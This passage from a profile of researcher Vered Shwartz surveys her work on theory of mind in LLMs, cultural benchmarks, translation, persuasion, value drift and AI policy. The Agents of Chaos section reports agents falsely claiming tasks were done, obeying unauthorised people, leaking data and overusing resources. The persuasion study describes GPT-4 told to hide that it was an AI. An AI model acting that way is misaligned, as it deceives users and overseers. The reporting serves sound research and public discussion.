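Kosinski accepted some of the criticism and made his test much harder. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, he added three control stories to each false-belief story. In the popcorn example, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. He then created a second version of all four stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate, and asked two questions about each of the eight stories. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve one task.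 A program choosing at random between two answers would do this about once in 65,536 attempts.

The results support the critics on the older models. The GPT-3 version that had solved 90% of the original tasks solved only 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% with the controls. GPT-4 did much better, solving 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about misleading labels and 60% of those about moved objects. The final version (2024) appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

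A rule such as "the character is always wrong" does not easily explain the 75% score, since it fails every control. But Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story do not include a transparent bag. He argued that a model may fail such a story because it lacks the concept of transparency, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about theory of mind. His argument is weaker for the stories where the object sits in plain view on top of the container, on which GPT-4 also scored 0%. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different question formats, which may explain some of the disagreement.

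They also disagreed about what a failure proves. Shapira and colleagues wrote that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have the ability in general. This seems too strict, because people also misread trick questions. Kosinski answered that failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, just as seeing a flock of white swans cannot prove that there are no black ones. That is true, but systematic failure on one kind of story is evidence about how a model reaches its answers.

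Shapira and colleagues also argued that nobody can test whether theory of mind emerged by itself in the models without seeing their training data, which may include descriptions of the psychological tests. Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write new stories, which reduces the risk that the models had memorised the answers. He also considered some exposure to similar stories necessary, since children seem to learn theory of mind partly in the same way.

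On this evidence, GPT-4 could track beliefs in many ordinary stories, but not reliably. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcomed Kosinski's controls but asked for tests of other explanations, such as learned associations, which animal researchers have long had to rule out.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that the stronger commercial models scored at or sometimes above the human average on standard tests, but does not settle whether the ability carries over to new situations. Street, Siy and colleagues found in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) that GPT-4 outscored adults on sixth-order questions, which nest one person's thoughts inside another's six levels deep. Although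 published in 2026, that paper also concerns older models.

### Training agents to model other people

Most of these tests make the model an observer that answers questions about a story. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, asked whether theory of mind helps a model that is taking part in a conversation. Shwartz is again the last author, and Carenini is among the others. Their system, ToMA, learns from simulated conversations. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The training works as follows:

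1. The model reads the situation, its own goal and the first few turns of the conversation. It writes two descriptions of what the speakers might believe, want, intend, feel or know.
2. For each description it writes two possible replies, which gives four pairs.
3. The program plays out each conversation for up to four more turns, with another language model as the partner.
4. A third model scores how far each speaker achieved their goal, from 0 to 10. The program averages the two scores and keeps pairs that reach at least 9, or the best pair if none does.
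5. The researchers train the original model on the selected pairs, so that it learns to write first the mental states and then the reply.

They tested ToMA on Sotopia, a collection of social scenarios. The table shows the average of three scores on the hard scenarios: goals (0 to 10), new knowledge (0 to 10) and the relationship between the speakers (−5 to 5). The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. Parameters are the adjustable values in a network.

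| Model | Unchanged | Prompted to describe mental states | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.11 | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.35 | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.58 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3.80 | 4.46 | not trained |

Prompting alone helped every model. To test whether the mental states mattered in training, Hwang and colleagues also trained versions on the replies alone. On the hard scenarios, the 7B model trained this way scored 3.83, lower than the same model with prompting and no training. Training it on mental states alone gave 4.34. Across all scenarios, the two kinds of training produced about the same score for that model, so the benefit of training on mental states is clearest in difficult conversations.

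In these tests, ToMA talked to a copy of itself. With untrained partners, the 7B version usually still did better than the prompted model, but the 3B version sometimes did worse on its own goal. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, scored the results. Three other models gave similar rankings, and human checkers considered 93.3% of GPT-5 mini's reasoning valid.

The method selects mental states that lead to good outcomes, whether or not they are accurate, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not trying to recover a speaker's true state of mind. ToMA therefore shows that writing down guesses about a partner can improve a conversation, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Kosinski. Hwang and colleagues also warned that people could use the same skill for scams and political manipulation, and recommended that such systems identify themselves as AI and avoid human names and faces.

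Newer benchmarks are also designed to connect mental states with behaviour. In *DialToM* (2026), models must infer a speaker's state of mind from a conversation and, in a separate task, use a description of that state to choose the most likely continuation. *EnactToM* (2026) tests embodied agents, which act in an environment and produce text.

### Whose culture do models know?

Shwartz's interest in common sense led her to ask whose common sense a model learns. She gave UBC Science an example from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, where the English entry for breakfast mentions pancakes and the Chinese entry mentions noodles. A model that learns mainly from English text may treat pancakes as the normal answer.

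Her earliest paper on the subject, "Good Night at 4 pm?! Time Expressions in Different Cultures" (2022), is about how the meaning of time expressions such as "morning" and "evening" varies between cultures. A program that uses the same hours for everyone will get the time wrong for some users.

Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) next sought to give COMeT, the model of causes and effects that Shwartz had used in Seattle, more varied knowledge. Collecting a dataset like ATOMIC from many cultures would be expensive, so for *GD-COMET* they trained the underlying language model, BART, in two stages. It first learned to restore hidden or shuffled words and sentences in 770,000 statements about different cultures from a collection called CANDLE. It then learned from ATOMIC-2020, the same data as the latest COMeT. They expected the cultural knowledge from the first stage to carry over into the model's predictions,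 which depends on the second stage not overwriting that knowledge.

Mehar Bhatia, then a master's student, also led the lab's work on images. In *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024), she, Shwartz and three colleagues introduced a benchmark for how well vision-language models understand different cultures. It covers concepts that exist everywhere and concepts specific to one place.

For text, Shwartz joined a larger team led from the University of Washington. *CulturalTeaming* (2024) presents an early version of the team's benchmark and describes how people, with AI assistance, tried to write questions that models would get wrong. Larger models already did fairly well on that version. The Chinese model Yi and the European Mistral models had mixed results on questions about the cultures of the places where they were developed. One possible reason is that the questions were in English,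 and a model may not be able to use in English what it learned in Chinese.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the set to 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru. The questions cover 17 topics, from food preferences to greetings, and five people independently checked each one. Human accuracy was 92.4%. On the hard version, leading models scored between 28.7% and 61.5%. The ACL published the paper in 2025, so these scores predate the models of 2026.

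Shwartz has also taken the issue to the public. In January 2024 she and Bhatia explained to UBC News why developers should train models on data from different cultures, in an interview with a headline about ChatGPT still having diversity issues after reading almost the whole internet. The next month she made the case in *The Conversation Canada*, in "Artificial intelligence needs to be trained on culturally diverse datasets to avoid bias". She also discussed it in interviews with ABC Radio Australia in 2024 and the WiAIR podcast in 2025.

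Shwartz told UBC Science that developers can prevent mistakes by building social norms and ethics into a system, even if, as some researchers argue, models merely reflect data from a biased world. More varied data would help fill gaps in a system's knowledge, but someone still has to decide which norms it should follow when cultures disagree.

Sorting cultures by country is also a problem, because people in one country may differ by region, religion, age or class, and some communities extend across borders. A question about breakfast in India has no single answer. Shwartz told UBC Science that even the Americans who supplied the social norms for her Seattle work disagreed widely about what was normal. Asking five people to verify a question tends to favour customs they agree on, and a model could learn those answers while still stereotyping the people they describe.

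Countries are still a practical starting point, because researchers can recruit people from each one and compare the results. A test by country will show if a model knows far less about Zimbabwe than about Canada, but a multiple-choice test of national customs can't measure whether the model responds well to a particular Zimbabwean.

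## Her book, public statements and studies of AI's effects, 2025 and 2026

### *Lost in Automatic Translation*

Cambridge University Press published Shwartz's book for general readers, *Lost in Automatic Translation*, in July 2025. Her first language is Hebrew, and the book draws on her experience of improving her English while working on software that processes it. She argues that translation programs and chatbots can help people communicate but do not yet remove the need to learn a language. The programs work much better for some languages than for others, and they often lack information that people in a conversation share.

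In UBC Language Sciences' *Q&A with Vered Shwartz* (2025), she gave her favourite example, a Hebrew cake recipe that said to preheat the oven to 180 degrees. Google Translate turned the sentence into perfect English. But the recipe didn't specify Celsius, which Israeli readers assume, and her Canadian partner is used to recipes in Fahrenheit. At 180°F, or about 82°C, the cake would have been underbaked.

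In 2018 Shwartz typed the letter "i" 76 times, separated by spaces, and asked Google Translate to translate it from Igbo, a language of southeastern Nigeria. It returned an English sentence about the book of the law of Moses. The program had been trained on sentences paired with their translations, but not to reject invalid input, so it produced fluent English anyway. Religious texts exist in many languages, and she thinks they probably made up a large part of the training data for languages like Igbo.

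In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook mistranslated his good-morning greeting into Hebrew as "attack them".

Ankerstein (2026), a linguist at Saarland University, reviewed *Lost in Automatic Translation* for the LINGUIST List and called it enjoyable and easy for non-experts to follow. She would have liked more on how the programs work, given that Shwartz is a computer scientist. She also doubted the book's warning that people may change how they communicate to suit the software and carry the habit into conversations with each other. She wrote that people have always adapted their style to the situation and will probably just add another style.

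Ankerstein also retested some of the book's examples in January 2026. ChatGPT no longer misread a headline that seemed to say Stevie Wonder would have kidney surgery during a concert. It also explained that tipping customs differ between countries, although Shwartz (2025), in *AI Language Technologies are Powerful*, had used tipping as an example of Western bias two months earlier. Shwartz warns in the book that some of its claims about what AI can't do may soon be out of date.

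### The persuasion study

Chatbots can also influence people's decisions. *Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in text chats about going to graduate school, switching to a vegan diet and buying an electric car. The persuaders always argued in favour. Shwartz is the last of the four authors. Chockkalingam also submitted the study as a UBC graduate thesis, *Comparing the persuasiveness of humans and large language models in persona-based dialogue* (2025).

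Eleven of the study's 33 participants were persuaders, and the other 22 played fictional characters who had not made up their minds. One character was Ethan, a 34-year-old teacher who likes the environmental benefits of electric cars but worries about the cost. There were 21 characters, seven for each decision, and 42 chats in all. Each character had one chat with a human persuader and one with GPT-4, and a different participant played the character each time.

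The human persuaders received general tips and some sample arguments, while GPT-4 received only the tips. The researchers told it to hide that it was an AI and to write no more than five sentences at a time, and they delayed its replies by 10 to 15 seconds. Before and after each chat, participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely their character was to make the change. They also rated how pleasant the conversation had been.

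| Decision | Change in likelihood: human | Change in likelihood: GPT-4 | Pleasantness: human | Pleasantness: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | +0.6 | +1.3 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Vegan diet | +0.4 | +1.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Electric car | +0.6 | +0.7 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Overall | +0.5 | +1.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

GPT-4 wrote about 400 words per chat, compared with 100 for the humans. It gave much more practical help, such as naming car brands or suggesting a dealer's used-car programme, with 6.6 such sentences per chat compared with 1.5. Practical help had the strongest positive correlation with persuasion (0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1). The humans asked roughly twice as many questions about the other person, but chats with more of these questions tended to be less persuasive. Chockkalingam and colleagues suggested that people typing one or two sentences at a time had to choose between asking questions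 and offering help.

The study is too small to measure GPT-4's advantage precisely, though it can suggest explanations. Each figure for a single decision is based on seven chats, and the paper gives no significance test for its main results. When two participants played the same character, their ratings before the chat differed by an average of 1 point, which is more than GPT-4's overall lead of 0.6. Participants also judged what a fictional person would do, and they did so immediately after a short conversation. Chockkalingam and colleagues acknowledged that real people with these dilemmas might react differently, and that the effect might not last.

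Nearly all the participants who talked to GPT-4 realised it was an AI, even though it had been instructed to hide this. They still rated it as more persuasive.

Larger studies have had mixed results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its position were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. Without that information, which is closer to the UBC set-up, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers studies in which models were more persuasive than humans, less persuasive, or about the same. In late 2025 *Nature* and *Science* published two further studies, one on voters in three countries and one on British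 political issues. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, took them as evidence that models can persuade.

UBC's *Should I go vegan* won an Outstanding Paper Award at the ACL's 2025 workshop on Social Influence in Conversations. UBC Computer Science lists the award under the names of the paper's four authors rather than its title, and this is their only paper in the workshop's proceedings.

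Shwartz discussed the study in an October 2025 interview, UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan* (2025), and warned that people could use persuasive models to manipulate others. She recommended teaching people how the models work and encouraging them to check where information comes from. She also suggested that companies could build in warnings for when a user writes harmful or suicidal text.

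### *Value Drifts*

A chatbot's influence also depends on the opinions it expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined when a model acquires them. Shwartz is one of the paper's seven authors. Mehar Bhatia, who had worked with her on culture at UBC, was by then at McGill University and the Mila institute.

Developers first train a model to predict text, then usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of the models throughout both stages and asked each copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. One question was whether a country should stop immigration. They took the questions from a collection by people in 75 countries, leaving out purely factual ones.

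Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. When two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements, they agreed with 92%. The average of the probabilities gave the model's "value" on a topic:

v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)] over all answers on topic T

From this they calculated two measures for each stance:

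- Drift magnitude is the stance's average probability at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start.
- Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

They tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When they trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. The probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps.

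The model's opinions depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Among the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. When the same Llama model was trained on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but models also learned opinions from the examples.

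Preference optimisation on two popular datasets had much less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues described the drift as minimal or absent. That description is somewhat too strong, because one algorithm, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, a larger shift than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

They suspected that the paired answers in these datasets differed mainly in style, so they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as better, the smallest Llama model's support on immigration rose by 0.53 under the DPO algorithm and by 0.15 under SimPO. It did not change under PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, but a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's opinions if the paired answers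 clearly disagree and the algorithm allows it.

The models were small, and the researchers did not study what opinions a model picks up from its initial training on text. They cite a 2026 blog post by Josh Engels and others that reports a similar pattern for the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

### *Agents of Chaos*

Newer systems, called agents, can take actions as well as produce text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory, files and access to a computer's command line. Six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, shared chat servers with people and other agents. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them normally or tried to make them fail.

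The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when it had not. Shapira and colleagues also describe unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

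This kind of test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The software was also unreliable, and people started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents could carry out limited tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to their owner.

Shwartz is one of 38 authors, along with Natalie Shapira, who led their earlier theory-of-mind study, and Tomer Ullman, whose altered stories inspired part of that study. *Science* and the German newspaper *Die Zeit* covered the results in March 2026.

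### Hallucination and legal research

The Igbo test was an early example of hallucination. In March 2026 Shwartz explained the problem to Cortes Currents, a local news outlet in British Columbia, for *Large Language Model AI Programs*. Predicting likely words makes a model's text fluent, but doesn't guarantee that it is true or even that it matches the text the model has processed. Web search gives a model newer information, but the model may still take a passage out of context.

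Shwartz called hallucination inherent to the way developers train language models. She said some tools reduce it, but she did not know whether anyone could solve it "within this paradigm". In October 2025 she had told UBC Science that companies should explore other approaches to AI.

False statements are especially harmful in law, where a lawyer may cite a case that does not exist. The legal research in Shwartz's lab includes a project with Caseway, a legal technology company. She told Cortes Currents that the main goal of the lab's current legal projects was to measure and reduce hallucination. She did not think models could give legal advice as well as an expert, but she thought they could explain the process to people without a lawyer and help lawyers search past cases. In medicine, the lab is trying to automate low-risk administrative work so that doctors have more time for decisions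 and patients.

She worries more about people trusting the answers than about the errors themselves. In the same interview she described going to a shop for a passport photo. The employee searched for the required size and told her that there were two, one of which the shop offered. The answer came from a summary by Google's Gemini, but the official government website gave the size that the shop did not offer. She said a less sceptical customer would have paid for the wrong photo.

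### Jobs and expert work

In June 2025, Shwartz told UBC Language Sciences that AI's long-term effect on jobs was still unknown. She worried that employers would cut costs by replacing people with models in sensitive fields, when they should be using the models to assist people.

By March 2026 she thought job losses had begun, especially in software engineering and writing. She also suspected that many employers were using AI as an excuse for layoffs, even though they could not automate the work well enough. She expected the pace of layoffs to slow and most jobs to change rather than disappear.

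Part of her reasoning was that models were "definitely not at the level of replacing most human experts on most economic tasks". One test of this is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

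Her judgement fits that score, which came five months earlier. But the score is now more than a year old and agents have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about current agents. An employer could also cut jobs long before an agent can do every project, because one person can check the work of several agents.

In November 2025 Shwartz wrote that she did not expect "dramatic breakthroughs anytime soon", because developers were running out of training data and would need new ideas.

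### Education, regulation and large-scale risks

Shwartz has repeatedly called for AI education. In June 2025 she proposed teaching critical thinking about AI in schools, and in March 2026 she said people should see the models as useful tools that make mistakes. She also holds developers responsible. She told UBC Language Sciences that developers have a financial reason to play down their products' faults, and that they put the warning about mistakes in tiny print at the bottom of the page. In March 2026 she told Cortes Currents that countries could pass laws making developers more liable for harm, so that developers would fix problems before releasing a product.

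A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, made the question of liability urgent in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker for misuse related to violence, but did not tell the police because it did not consider the threat "imminent", according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, pointed out that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to report such danger, so each company decides for itself.

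Shwartz lists three CBC items on the case among her media work for February and March 2026, including one on when AI companies should alert police. She called for more liability in the same period, but that does not settle when companies should report a user. Companies that fear lawsuits might report more users, including many who would never hurt anyone, so lawmakers would still have to specify how serious a threat must be to justify a report.

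Shwartz told UBC Language Sciences in June 2025 that some companies talk about "existential threats" from AI to make their products seem powerful. She said this distracts people from the harm that flawed products are already causing. Her criticism of the companies' motives and priorities doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, since a company could benefit from talking about a danger that is also real.

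In September 2026 a former Anthropic employee claimed that AI developers believe their models could threaten all human life by the end of the decade. UBC News' *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026) listed Shwartz among the university's experts whom journalists could contact, with AI technology and AI ethics as her subjects.
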